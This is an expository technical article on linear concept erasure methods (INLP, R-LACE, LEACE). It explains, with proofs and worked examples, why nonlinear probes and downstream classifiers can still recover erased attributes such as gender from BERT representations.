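# Recovery of linearly erased concepts by nonlinear probes and downstream layers

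## What linear concept erasure is and what it promises

Linear concept erasure removes a chosen property from the vectors, or lists of numbers, that a neural network computes for its inputs. A language model's vectors usually contain more information than any single task needs, such as the gender of the person described or the part of speech of a word. An erasure method fits a simple edit to the vectors, after which no linear classifier, meaning one that scores an input by a weighted sum of its numbers, should predict the property any better than it could without the vector. The idea goes back to 2016, when Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues removed a gender direction from word vectors, and researchers have since used it mainly to make classifiers fairer and to find out what networks rely on. The guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers, which can often predict the erased property from the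 edited vectors, sometimes almost as well as before.

Concept erasure is usually tested on gender in biographies. Bias in Bios, a dataset of nearly 400,000 short biographies from the web, labels each person with a binary gender and one of 28 professions. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, computes a vector of 768 numbers for each biography at a marker placed before the text. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022), a linear classifier predicted gender from these vectors with 99.32% accuracy. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) applied the linear erasure method of the same name to such vectors, after which logistic regression predicted gender no better than chance.

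In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) ran LEACE on the same kind of vectors and then trained a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that can draw curved boundaries, on the result. The MLP predicted gender with 98.6% accuracy, compared with 99.4% before the edit and 53.5% for always guessing the more common gender. The two LEACE experiments come from different groups but use the same dataset, model and eraser. The edit removed only one of the 768 dimensions and moved accuracy on profession from 80.0% to 79.8%, and this small change is much of its appeal. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, October 2026) still describes linear methods as protecting only against linear adversaries.

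### Terms

A *representation*, written X, is the vector of numbers a network produces for an input at a given layer. A *concept*, written Z, is a labelled property of the input to be removed. A *probe* is a classifier trained separately to predict the concept from representations. A *nonlinear probe*, such as an MLP, can learn curved boundaries. A *linear eraser* is a map r(x) = Px + b, with P a matrix and b a constant vector, whose output should be useless to linear probes. The *majority baseline* is the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. For gender in the biographies it is 53.5%, because the two groups differ slightly in size. *Recovery* means that some probe beats this baseline after erasure. A *downstream classifier* uses the erased representations for another task, such as predicting profession.

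Researchers edit vectors rather than the text itself because deleting the words that reveal a concept does not remove enough information about it. In *TaCo*, Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues (2023) trained RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, on biographies without explicit gender words such as pronouns, and it still predicted gender with more than 90% accuracy.

### Three linear erasers

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, then projects every representation onto the subspace orthogonal to the classifier's weight vector, so that the classifier gives every input the same score. A new classifier can usually still predict the concept from another direction, so INLP repeats these steps until no linear classifier beats the majority baseline. For a binary concept, each round removes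 one dimension, and the total can be large. The 2020 experiments used 300 classifiers on BERT's biography vectors.

R-LACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure) looks for the whole projection at once. Ravfogel and colleagues set up a minimax game in which a linear predictor with weights θ minimises its loss on the concept while a projection P, allowed to remove only k dimensions, maximises that same loss:

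min over θ, max over P, of Σ loss(z, θᵀPx)

R-LACE alternates gradient steps on θ and on P. Because the set of projections is hard to search, R-LACE searches a convex version of it and rounds the result to a projection at the end. On the BERT biographies, removing a single dimension with R-LACE reduced linear accuracy on gender to 52.48%, while one round of INLP left it at 98.98%. INLP needed about 100 rounds to match R-LACE. By then, accuracy on profession had dropped from 79.14% to 71.94%, compared with 78.86% for R-LACE.

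LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) has no training loop. Belrose and colleagues derived a formula for the affine edit that blocks every linear predictor while moving the vectors as little as possible in mean squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺ Π W (x − E[X])

Here W rescales the centred data so that it varies equally in all directions, Π projects onto the rescaled directions that covary with the concept labels, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula subtracts only the part of each vector that is linearly correlated with the concept. It requires only means and covariances, and it ran about a hundred times faster than R-LACE in Belrose and colleagues' comparison on BERT.

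### V-information

The MLP and the logistic regression got the same vectors and came to opposite results, so "the information in the vector" needs a definition that depends on who is predicting. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply one. They start from a *predictive family* V, a set of predictors that each turn an input into a probability distribution over the labels. The family must satisfy one condition: for any distribution that one of its predictors can output, V also contains a predictor that outputs this distribution whatever the input. A predictor from V therefore always has the option of ignoring the input. They then define two entropies:

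H_V(Z) = inf over f in V of E[ −log f[∅](Z) ]

H_V(Z | X) = inf over f in V of E[ −log f[X](Z) ]

The symbol ∅ stands for no input. Each quantity is the lowest expected cross-entropy loss that any predictor in V can reach, without the representation in the first line and with it in the second. V-information is the difference:

I_V(X → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | X)

If V contains every possible function, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information I(X; Z), the standard measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If V contains only linear regressions with Gaussian noise of a fixed size, it equals R² up to a scaling factor. Enlarging V never raises the conditional entropy, since the larger family includes all the old predictors. So a concept that is safe from MLPs is also safe from the linear models they include, but safety from linear models does not imply safety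 from MLPs.

In the biographies, the gender label has a 53.5% majority and an entropy of 0.996 bits. After LEACE, the V-information for logistic regression is zero or very close to it, but an MLP still predicts gender with a 1.4% error rate. By Fano's inequality, which relates error rates to entropy, that error rate leaves at most about 0.106 bits of uncertainty. If the measured accuracy is the true one, the erased vectors therefore still hold at least 0.89 of the 0.996 bits of Shannon information about gender. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information and low usable information.

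### Guardedness

The word for what an eraser achieves is *guardedness*, and its definition has shifted over the years. In 2020 Ravfogel and colleagues called a set of vectors guarded with respect to a class of classifiers if no classifier in that class predicts the concept better than the majority guess. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, moved the definition onto V-information. A function h *ε-guards* X with respect to Z over V if

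I_V(h(X) → Z) < ε

When V is the family of log-linear models (logistic regression and its multiclass softmax version), they call the property log-linear guardedness. Belrose and colleagues generalised from cross-entropy to any non-negative loss that is convex in the prediction. Their *linear guardedness* holds when no linear predictor b + Wx reaches a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. They prove that this holds exactly when every class of the concept has the same mean vector, which makes the closed formula possible.

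The accuracy version and the loss version do not always agree. Suppose a representation consists of two independent numbers, a and b, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the concept is whether their signs agree. Both classes have the mean (0, 0), so logistic regression minimizes its loss by setting all weights to zero and every probability to one half, and the vectors linearly guard the concept. Yet the linear rule "answer *agree* only if a + b is greater than 1" is right on three of the four possible points, against a majority baseline of 50%. The guarantee of linear guardedness therefore applies to linear models fitted with a convex loss, which include nearly all linear models used in practice. This is slightly weaker than a guarantee that no linear rule works.

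### Why later processing can bring a concept back

Suppose an eraser edits a representation and a later layer T computes something from the edited vector alone. The concept, the edited vector and the later layer then form a chain, Z → r(X) → T, in which T depends on Z only through r(X). For such chains Shannon's theory has the data-processing inequality:

I(T; Z) ≤ I(r(X); Z)

No computation on the edited vector can add information about the concept, so if an eraser reduced I(r(X); Z) to zero, no network of any size could recover the concept from that vector. The data processing inequality guarantees this only when the edited vector is the sole input. A later layer that also takes unedited vectors as input, such as those from other words in the text, can get the concept from them.

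V-information does not obey this inequality in general. Xu and colleagues give the example of encryption. An encrypted message and its plain text have the same Shannon information about any label, because unlimited computation can turn either into the other. But if V is a family of ordinary language classifiers, they can use the plain text and almost nothing in the encrypted text, so decryption increases V-information. *Data Checklist* (2024) similarly notes that a computed feature creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable.

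The same thing happens in the four-point example without any cryptography. Suppose the next layer has two ReLU units that compute max(0, a + b) and max(0, −a − b). Their outputs add up to 2 when the signs agree and to 0 when they differ, so a linear probe on this layer predicts the concept perfectly. The layer leaves the Shannon information about the concept at one bit but raises the V-information for log-linear models from zero to one bit.

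Recovery is possible because a linear eraser removes only what linear predictors can use. It does not limit how much Shannon information about the concept remains. Any computation that makes the remaining encoding linearly readable undoes the protection, whether it happens in a probe or in the network's next layer. How often and how completely real networks do this is an empirical question.

### Two uses that rest on the guarantee

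The oldest application of linear concept erasure is hiding a protected attribute from a later classifier. In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues described how to do this for a deep network that predicts, for example, profession. They split the trained network into an encoder and a final linear layer, fit an eraser for gender on the encoder's output, insert it between the two parts, and retrain only the final layer on the erased vectors. They argued that the final layer cannot use gender because it is linear and its inputs are linearly guarded. Ravfogel and colleagues later proved this for classifiers with two output classes under certain assumptions, but a classifier with more classes can leak the concept through its predictions. The INLP paper warned that the method does not protect attributes from nonlinear classifiers, and the R-LACE paper also advised passing erased vectors only to linear classifiers.

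The other application, *amnesic probing*, tests whether a network uses a concept. The experimenter erases the concept from the activations at one layer, runs the remaining layers, and measures how much the network's behaviour changes. A large change suggests that the network relied on the concept, provided the erasure removed the concept and little else, so the choice of eraser matters. Belrose and colleagues repeated an earlier amnesic experiment on BERT with 18 part-of-speech categories. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, compared with 17 for LEACE, and still left part of speech predictable above the majority baseline. Any damage INLP did to BERT's word predictions could therefore have come from losing other information in the 360 dimensions.

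Erasing part of speech with LEACE changed BERT's accuracy at filling in hidden words only mildly up to layer 8 and reduced it most at layer 11. Belrose and colleagues concluded that the causal effect of part of speech is concentrated in layer 11. But the same pattern could appear in a network that uses part of speech throughout, because an early erasure leaves many nonlinear layers that can make the concept linearly readable again, while an erasure at layer 11 of 12 leaves almost none. The LEACE paper states an assumption that would rule this out, namely that if no predictor in a class V beats a constant guess, the model cannot use the concept either, at least if V is expressive enough relative to the model. Linear predictors are much less expressive than the rest of a deep network, so this assumption is weakest for the early layers, where the small effects appeared.

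## What equal class means leave behind

Belrose and colleagues proved that a representation X linearly guards a concept Z exactly when all classes have the same mean, E[X | Z = z] = E[X]. A linear eraser therefore only has to equalize the class means, and the classes can still differ in any other way. One class may spread more widely around the shared mean than another, or form two clusters where another forms one, and nonlinear probes can use these differences to recover Z.

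### The theorem and its proof

Equal means have an equivalent form in terms of covariance, which is the form that erasers use. Let Z_j be 1 for members of class j and 0 for everyone else. For any coordinate i of the representation,

Cov(X_i, Z_j) = P(Z = j) · (E[X_i | Z = j] − E[X_i])

These covariances are all zero exactly when the class means are equal. An affine eraser r(x) = Px + b therefore works exactly when P maps every column of the cross-covariance matrix between X and Z to zero. With k classes that matrix has rank at most k − 1, which is why LEACE removed only one dimension for gender and 17 for the 18 parts of speech. Some older methods, such as spectral attribute removal and mean projection, also meet this condition and so have the same guarantee as LEACE, though they generally move the vectors further.

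The argument that equal means are enough applies to any linear predictor b + Wx and any non-negative loss L that is convex in the prediction.

1. Split the expected loss by class. It equals Σ P(z) · E[L(b + WX, z) | Z = z], summed over the classes z.
2. Apply Jensen's inequality, which states that the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. The loss on class z is then at least L(E[b + WX | Z = z], z).
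3. Use linearity. The predictor's average output on class z is its output at the class mean, b + W E[X | Z = z].
4. Use the equal means. That output is b + W E[X] for every class, so the expected loss is at least Σ P(z) · L(b + W E[X], z).

The last expression is the loss of a predictor that outputs b + W E[X] for every input, so every linear predictor has at least as high a loss as some constant predictor.

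Jensen's inequality requires a convex loss. Cross-entropy and squared error are convex, but the error rate isn't, which is why a linear rule could beat the majority baseline in the four-point example. The proof also requires a linear predictor. An MLP's average output over a class generally differs from its output at the class mean, so the argument generally fails for MLPs.

The converse is easiest to see with cross-entropy. The best constant predictor gives each class j its base rate p_j and has all weights at zero. At that point the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights for class j is

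E[(p_j − Z_j) X] = −Cov(X, Z_j)

If any covariance is nonzero, a small step against the gradient lowers the loss, so a linear predictor beats the constant one. Belrose and colleagues prove this for a wider set of losses, including cross-entropy.

### Two limits that apply even to linear readers

The theorem concerns a probability distribution, but LEACE is fitted to a sample. It makes the class means equal on that sample, and they will differ slightly on new data. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) compared five ways of locating a concept's subspace in HuBERT, a speech model. LEACE performed best overall but left substantial leakage about phones (speech sounds) and speakers on unseen data. The same problem appeared for gender and profession in a fine-tuned BERT. Fitting on more data should reduce this kind of leakage, since sample means converge to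 the true means.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a linear score can still rank two classes better than chance when their means are equal. Suppose one class always has the value 0, while the other has +1 three times out of four and −3 otherwise. Both means are 0, but a random member of the second class has a higher value than a random member of the first 75% of the time. This probability is the AUROC, and chance is 50%. A logistic regression fitted to these data would give every input the same score, so its AUROC would be exactly 50%. An auditor who fits a linear probe to the eraser's own fitting data will therefore always find chance performance after LEACE, and that result is no evidence about new data.

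### A concept stored in the variance

More data does not help when the concept affects something other than the mean. Let X be a single number and let the two classes be equally common. X is +1 or −1 in class A and +3 or −3 in class B, with equal chance of either sign.

Both classes have mean 0, so the covariance between X and the label is zero and LEACE returns every x unchanged. The best logistic regression puts zero weight on x, gives each class a probability of one half and has a loss of ln 2, about 0.693. Any nonzero weight increases the loss. For example, a weight of 1 with no bias raises the average loss to about 1.18, because the model gives the correct class a very low probability at x = −3.

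x still determines the label. Two ReLU units compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and their sum is |x|. This is 1 for every member of class A and 3 for every member of class B. Logistic regression on |x| can put its boundary at 2 and make no errors, and its loss approaches zero as the weight grows.

LEACE's guarantee holds exactly here, so the erasure has not technically failed. Even an eraser with access to the labels could satisfy the same condition without hiding anything. Belrose and colleagues derive one, Oracle LEACE, which amounts to shifting each class so that its mean equals the overall mean. The shift is zero in this example, and in general it leaves each class's shape unchanged.

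Class covariances also differ in real networks. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) adds a step after LEACE to remove the leading directions of that difference. Its tests include 13 language models.

Belrose and colleagues list one more equivalent condition, *linear statistical parity*, under which every linear predictor has the same average score in every class. Decisions based on those scores can still differ between classes. In the example, the score x averages 0 in both classes, but the rule "x is greater than 2" selects half of class B and none of class A. Ravfogel and colleagues study what this kind of gap means for downstream classifiers.

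### Equal means overall, unequal means within groups

Class means that are equal overall can also differ within a subgroup, where a linear probe could read the difference. Let W be a second binary label, such as whether a biography describes a nurse, and suppose W is associated with gender. He et al. prove that no edit can make gender linearly unreadable both overall and within each value of W unless it also makes W linearly unreadable.

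The reason is short. Suppose gender is linearly unreadable within each group, so that men and women share the mean m₁ among nurses and the mean m₀ among everyone else. Write π_z for the share of nurses in gender z. The overall mean for gender z is then m₀ + π_z (m₁ − m₀), and the two genders' means differ by

(π₁ − π₀)(m₁ − m₀)

Nursing is associated with gender, so π₁ and π₀ differ. If the gender means agreed within both groups, the overall means could agree only if m₁ = m₀, and by the equal-means theorem nursing would then be linearly unreadable. LEACE equalizes the overall means, so if nursing remains linearly readable, the gender means must differ within at least one of the two groups.

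He and colleagues found this residue when they applied LEACE to image vectors from four vision models, using 85 pairs of attributes in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. The erased attribute remained readable within groups for all four models. They also tested chest X-rays, where the task was to diagnose a collapsed lung and the attribute to hide was a chest tube. The tube was still detectable within each diagnosis, even though a probe that ignored the diagnosis predicted the tube less well than the diagnosis alone did. For anyone who already knows the other label, the overall guarantee is therefore weaker than it appears.

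### Matching more moments

A natural response to the variance example is to equalize the variances too. Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, work out what this buys. They consider *polynomial predictors* of degree N, whose output for each class is a polynomial of degree N in the coordinates of x:

η(x) = b + Σ A⁽ⁿ⁾ · (products of n coordinates of x), summed over n from 1 to N

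A polynomial predictor of degree N is linear when N = 1, and when N = 2 it can also use squares and products of pairs of coordinates. The *moments* of order n are the averages of all products of n coordinates. The order-1 moments are the means, and together with the order-2 moments they give the covariances. Quirke and Belrose prove that if every moment up to order N is the same in every class, no polynomial predictor of degree N beats the best constant predictor under any convex loss. They also prove the converse for cross-entropy and similar losses.

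Their result follows from the equal-means theorem because a polynomial in x is a linear function of a longer vector that lists x and all products of its entries up to degree N. The class means of that longer vector are the class moments of x. By the same reasoning, a linear readout of any fixed set of features fails exactly when the features have equal class means. A trained MLP learns its own features, so it only needs to learn one whose mean differs between classes. In the variance example, |x| is such a feature, with class means 1 and 3.

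Matching each further order of moments blocks a larger family of predictors but leaves the next order available. In the variance example the second moments are 1 and 9, so a quadratic predictor separates the classes. The variances become equal if class A is still +1 or −1 with equal chance, but class B is 0 with probability 3/4 and +2 or −2 with probability 1/8 each. The means are then both 0, the second moments both 1 and the third moments both 0, so no linear, quadratic or cubic predictor can do better than a constant. The fourth moments still differ, at 1 and 4, and the degree-4 polynomial (x² − 1)² separates the classes perfectly because it is 0 for all of class A and at least 1 for all of class B.

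The moment hierarchy describes polynomial predictors, and an MLP need not follow it. The function | |x| − 1 | is 0 on class A and 1 on class B, and a single hidden layer of four ReLU units can compute it on these values. A small network can therefore recover a concept that no cubic predictor can.

The number of values to estimate also grows quickly with the order of the moment. A BERT vector with 768 coordinates has 768 means, 295,296 distinct second moments and about 75.8 million distinct third moments. Bias in Bios has fewer than 400,000 biographies from which to estimate them.

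Quirke and Belrose found a further problem with quadratic erasure in their own method, QLEACE. QLEACE gives every class the same mean and covariance by applying a different affine map to each class, chosen to move the vectors as little as possible. In the first variance example, it would double the values of class A and shrink those of class B by a third, which puts both classes at +2 and −2 and hides the label completely. But in real data such as images, pixel values lie in a box between 0 and 255, and a separate map for each class stretches the box into a different shape for each class. This adds information about the label to higher-order statistics, and some image networks that Quirke and Belrose trained learned to use it. QLEACE also requires the label of every vector it edits, which a user who wants to erase gender from new biographies won't have. Their label-free version applies the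 same map to every vector, but removes only part of the covariance difference.

### What it would take to stop every predictor

For vectors of bounded size, classes that agree on the moments of every order have identical distributions. The vector and the label are then independent, the Shannon information between them is zero, and no predictor can learn anything about the label from the vector. If the distributions of two classes differ, one class falls into some region of the vector space more often than the other, and a predictor that checks whether a vector is in that region gains information about the label.

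This doesn't have to destroy the representation. In the first variance example, replace x by its sign. Both classes then become +1 or −1 with equal chance, so the label is gone, and one of the original two bits in x survives. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives the general ceiling. If r(X) has no Shannon information about Z, then

I(r(X); X) ≤ H(X | Z)

where H(X | Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains once the concept is known. This is H(X) − I(X; Z), so the minimum loss is just the information that X holds about the concept. For gender in the biographies, that is less than one bit. The ceiling isn't always reachable, and the result assumes finitely many possible vectors and no vector that occurs in more than one class. Still, it gives no reason to think that perfect erasure must be costly in principle.

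The eraser is hard to find without knowing the class distributions. The sign function works in the example because the four possible values and their probabilities are known. The 2025 paper builds its erasers by pairing outcomes of the different class distributions, so this method also requires knowing those distributions. A sample is a poor substitute because, even if the class means are exactly equal on the fitting data, a lookup table can recover every label in that data when every biography has its own vector. The only general protection is to make vectors from different classes coincide. Any useful guarantee against all predictors therefore has to be about the underlying distribution, which nobody knows for biographies from the web.

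Belrose and colleagues conjecture that it is intractable to edit X nondestructively so that a general nonlinear adversary cannot recover Z, unless the process that generated X is known in detail. The conjecture is limited to nondestructive edits because replacing every vector with zeros would erase everything without any computation. They have no proof, but they suspect that erasing a concept is at least as hard as extracting it, and they observe that erasers fitted against one kernel classifier protect poorly against others.

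In their worst case, one part of a vector is an encrypted copy of the gender label. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key could tell that part from random noise, so nobody could find and remove it while leaving the useful parts intact. But if a known algorithm generated the data, one could remove the step from the algorithm that lets gender influence the vector.

The cryptographic case supports the intractability conjecture less than it first seems to. A probe without the key can't read the label, so no erasure is needed against it. The risk is a probe that has the key, and later layers of the same network could act as one because training fits them to the earlier layers' encoding. The biographies also show little sign that gender was hidden this way, since an ordinary MLP recovered it almost as well after LEACE as before. That encoding was easy to read with a curved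 boundary, so the conjecture isn't needed to explain why LEACE left it there.

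## When linear guardedness protects a downstream classifier and when it fails

The equal-means theorem covers probes trained to predict the concept. A downstream classifier is trained for a different task, such as predicting profession, but its predictions still reveal gender if they differ between men and women. In the INLP paper, Ravfogel and colleagues assumed that a linear last layer could not leak the concept this way once the concept was linearly guarded in the layer's inputs. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues took the same view of any model whose input vectors let a probe predict the concept no better than chance, writing that the information "cannot be used by the model".

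In their 2022 paper on log-linear guardedness, Ravfogel and colleagues identified the flaw. A linear classifier with K output classes first computes K scores, or *logits*, one weighted sum per class. If the concept classes have equal means in the input, they also have equal means in every logit, so logistic regression on the logits does no better than a constant. But the classifier's output is its top-scoring class, or the probabilities that the softmax function makes from the scores:

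p_i = exp(s_i) / Σ exp(s_j), summed over the classes j

Both of these steps are nonlinear, so Ravfogel and colleagues measured how much the predicted class Ŷ reveals about the concept Z. Their measure, I_V(Ŷ → Z), is the V-information available to a second log-linear model that sees only Ŷ.

The amnesic probing results already contained a likely example of this failure. Elazar and colleagues used INLP to remove 264 directions from BERT's vectors, after which a linear probe for 12 part-of-speech tags fell to the majority baseline of 31.76%. BERT's word-prediction layer still picked the right word from the same erased vectors 61.92% of the time, down from 94.12%. A table that looks up the predicted word's part of speech is a linear model with one weight per word and tag. Elazar and colleagues did not test such a table, and some English words have several possible tags, but it should do far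 better than 32%. The word-prediction layer is linear up to its final choice among about 30,000 words, and the earlier argument left out this nonlinear step.

### Two output classes

For a binary concept and a classifier with two output classes, Ravfogel and colleagues proved that the output leaks no more than the input does. The proof uses a restricted family of predictors. A *δ-discretized log-linear model* computes a probability σ(α·x + γ) as logistic regression does, with σ the logistic function, and then rounds it to one of two values:

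ρ_δ(p) = δ if p ≥ 1/2, and 1 − δ otherwise

With δ = 0.9, the model assigns 90% probability to one label on one side of its boundary and 90% to the other label on the other side, regardless of the input's distance from the boundary. Ravfogel and colleagues call this family of models V^δ.

The main step is a lemma about stacking two models. Let h(x) be the erased vector, and let the downstream classifier output Ŷ = 1 when θ·h(x) + φ > 0 and Ŷ = 0 otherwise. A second model q from V^δ then predicts the concept from Ŷ. Because Ŷ has only two values, q can behave in only four ways, and one model from V^δ that reads h(x) directly can reproduce each of them:

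- If q favours concept label 0 whatever Ŷ is, a model with zero weights and a positive bias does the same.
- If q favours label 1 whatever Ŷ is, zero weights and a negative bias do the same.
- If q favours label 0 when Ŷ = 1 and label 1 when Ŷ = 0, the weights θ and bias φ do the same.
- If q favours label 1 when Ŷ = 1 and label 0 when Ŷ = 0, the weights −θ and bias −φ do the same.

The lemma assumes that no vector lies exactly on the classifier's boundary. The theorem then takes three steps.

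1. Without any input, the best loss on Z is H_{V^δ}(Z), which is the same number whether the second model later gets Ŷ or h(X).
2. Every q that reads Ŷ has a counterpart that reads h(X) and makes the same predictions, so the best loss from h(X) is at most the best loss from Ŷ.
3. Subtracting these losses from H_{V^δ}(Z) gives I_{V^δ}(Ŷ → Z) ≤ I_{V^δ}(h(X) → Z). If the right side is below ε, so is the left.

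This is a data-processing inequality, which V-information lacks in general. It holds here because stacking two members of V^δ never leads out of V^δ.

The proof depends on the rounding. A model that takes Ŷ as input can give label 0 a probability of 1/3 on one side of a boundary and nearly 1 on the other. A logistic regression on h(x) cannot jump like this, because its probability changes smoothly along the direction of its weights.

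Rounding also changes what guardedness means. If a discretized model with δ above 1/2 is right on a share a of the inputs, its loss is −a ln δ − (1 − a) ln(1 − δ). Let a* be the best accuracy of any linear threshold rule, meaning a rule that compares one weighted sum with one cutoff, and let a₀ be the majority baseline. Then

I_{V^δ}(h(X) → Z) = (a* − a₀) · ln(δ / (1 − δ))

So guardedness over V^δ is a condition on accuracy, up to a constant factor. This makes the theorem nearly obvious, because a two-class prediction is itself a linear threshold rule and so can't predict the concept better than the best such rule.

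### A bound on unequal predictions

Ravfogel and colleagues also proved a result that uses accuracy directly. A function h ε-guards X in accuracy if no linear classifier on h(X) beats the majority baseline by ε or more. They measure unfairness by the *independence gap*, which compares how often the two concept groups receive each prediction:

GAP = Σ | P(Ŷ = y | Z = 0) − P(Ŷ = y | Z = 1) |, summed over the outputs y

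If the two concept groups are equally large, h ε-guards X in accuracy, and the downstream classifier is linear with two outputs, then the gap is at most 4ε.

The proof turns the downstream classifier into a probe. Let g be the difference between the rates at which group 1 and group 0 receive the output 1. With only two outputs, the rates for output 0 differ by the same amount, so GAP = 2|g|. Now use Ŷ as a guess for Z. With equal groups, this guess is right with probability

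½ · P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 1) + ½ · P(Ŷ = 0 | Z = 0) = ½ + g/2

If g is negative, the opposite guess is right with probability ½ + |g|/2. Both guesses are linear threshold rules, so their accuracy is below ½ + ε. Therefore |g| is below 2ε and the gap is below 4ε. For example, if the best threshold rule beats chance by two percentage points, a two-class profession classifier selects men and women at rates that differ by at most four percentage points.

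The bound requires the two groups to be balanced only across the whole dataset, so it holds even if almost all nurses are women and almost all surgeons are men. Without overall balance it fails, because always guessing the larger group is then accurate enough to hide large differences between the groups. Suppose one group makes up 10% of the data, and the representation is a single number x that is 1 for 80% of this group and for 10% of everyone else. The rule "x = 1 means the small group" is right 89% of the time, while always guessing the large group is right 90% of the time. Accuracy therefore shows no leak, but a classifier that selects everyone with x = 1 selects 80% of the small group and 10% of the large one.

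Olfat and Aswani (2018), in *Convex Formulations for Fair Principal Component Analysis*, had avoided this problem by defining protection in terms of selection rates. A representation is Δ-fair for a family of classifiers if the two groups' selection rates differ by at most Δ for every classifier in the family and every threshold. The same limit then applies to any classifier chosen from that family to predict another binary label, whatever the group sizes.

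Such a limit is hard to certify from data. Finding the best linear threshold rule is NP-hard in general, so the accuracy of a fitted probe gives only a lower bound on ε. Olfat and Aswani also prove a bound on how far the true Δ can exceed the largest difference in a sample of size n. For linear classifiers in d dimensions, the main term is 8√((d + 1)/n). With BERT's 768 dimensions and the 255,710 training biographies that Ravfogel and colleagues used, that term is 0.44, and reducing it to 0.05 would take nearly 20 million biographies. The bound is a worst case and the true error is probably much smaller, but a sample of this size doesn't give a tight guarantee. Measuring the selection rates of the one classifier that will be used is much easier.

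### When the task is associated with the concept

Equal selection rates reduce the accuracy a classifier can reach if the task label is more common in one group than in the other. If 60% of the women and 10% of the men in a dataset are nurses, a perfect nurse classifier selects women and men at exactly those rates, so a classifier that keeps the two rates close has to make mistakes. Kleindessner, Donini and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning*, note that this limit applies to any predictor with equal selection rates.

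Giving women and men equal means is enough to distort the scores. By the subgroup result of He and colleagues, if a linear score still puts nurses above others after erasure, it must put women below men on average in at least one of the two job groups. If the distance between nurses and others is the same for both genders, and 60% of women and 10% of men are nurses, women's scores are lower in both groups by half that distance (0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5).

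He and colleagues convert this shift into ranking accuracy by assuming that scores are normally distributed with the same spread in all four groups. When the mean scores of nurses and non-nurses of the same gender are two standard deviations apart, a nurse outranks a non-nurse of the same gender 92% of the time. A female nurse outranks a male non-nurse only 76% of the time, and a male nurse outranks a female non-nurse 98% of the time.

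In the INLP paper, Ravfogel and colleagues warned that gender might remain predictable among nurses even if it was unpredictable in the whole dataset. They trained each round's gender classifier on biographies from one randomly chosen profession, which pushes towards guardedness within professions. He and colleagues' incompatibility result implies that no edit can achieve exact guardedness both within each profession and across the whole dataset while profession stays linearly readable and associated with gender.

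### Loss-based protection is weaker than threshold-based protection

LEACE equalizes class means, so no linear predictor can achieve a lower convex loss than the best constant predictor. The theorem for two output classes and the 4ε bound require that no linear threshold rule be more accurate than a constant guess, which equal means do not guarantee.

The sign-agreement points form four equally likely clusters, at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) for one value of the concept and at (1, −1) and (−1, 1) for the other. Their V-information about the concept is zero for log-linear models, yet the rule "x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1" predicts the concept correctly 75% of the time. A downstream classifier that uses this rule selects half of one group and none of the other, so its output Ŷ carries 0.31 bits about the concept. The two-class theorem is therefore false for ordinary log-linear models. In V^δ with δ =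 0.9, the same representation has 0.79 bits of V-information, so the theorem's premise fails and the example does not contradict it.

Outliers make the difference much larger. Suppose X is 0 for everyone in class A, −1 for 90% of class B, and +9 for the other 10%, so both means are 0. Predicting class B when X is below −0.5 is correct for all of class A and 90% of class B, which is 95% accuracy if the classes are equal in size. If the outliers are at +M instead, the means are equal when outliers make up 1/(M + 1) of class B, and the accuracy is 1 − 1/(2(M + 1)). This approaches 100% as M grows, so equal means set no limit below 100% on the accuracy of a linear rule.

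Logistic regression misses the 95% rule because its loss grows with the size of a mistake. A model with slope −1 and its boundary at −0.5 has a loss of 0.47 on each point it classifies correctly, but 9.5 on each outlier. Its average loss is 0.93, against 0.69 for a constant guess of one half, so training sets the weight to zero and the probe has chance accuracy. A linear probe with any other convex loss also fails, because no linear predictor can have a lower loss than the best constant. A downstream classifier is trained on profession labels, and this training doesn't push its weights to zero when they line up with gender.

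Ravfogel and colleagues illustrate the difference between loss and accuracy with a classifier that gives the correct label a probability barely above one half on every input. Its accuracy is perfect, but its loss is close to that of a coin flip. However, this is only one classifier in the family, and multiplying its weights by a large number would bring its loss close to zero, so the representation would not be guarded. The four clusters and the outlier example are stronger cases because no choice of weights would lower the loss.

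Linear statistical parity in *LEACE* concerns average scores, whereas in fairness research statistical parity usually means equal selection rates, P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = z) = P(Ŷ = 1), which Kleindessner and colleagues call demographic parity. The LEACE proof covers only functions of the form f(x) = b + Wx, so it does not cover yes-or-no decisions or probabilities. In the outlier example, a classifier with the score x gives both classes an average score of 0, but its average probability σ(x) is 50% for class A and 34% for class B.

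Equal average scores are sometimes the protection a user wants. If a linear regression predicts salary from vectors that linearly guard gender, its average prediction is the same for men and women.

### When equal means are enough

For some distributions, equal group means protect against every classifier. Kleindessner and colleagues prove this when each group has a Gaussian distribution and both have the same covariance matrix. A Gaussian is fully determined by its mean and covariance, so the groups are identical once their means match. The result depends on equal covariances. If a score is Gaussian with mean 0 in both groups but has a standard deviation of 1 in one group and 2 in the other, a cutoff at 1.36 selects 8.7% of the first group and 24.8% of the second. Olfat and Aswani therefore match the covariances as well as the means. Avitan and colleagues found differing class covariances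 in real networks, so the Gaussian theorem does not remove the need to check selection rates.

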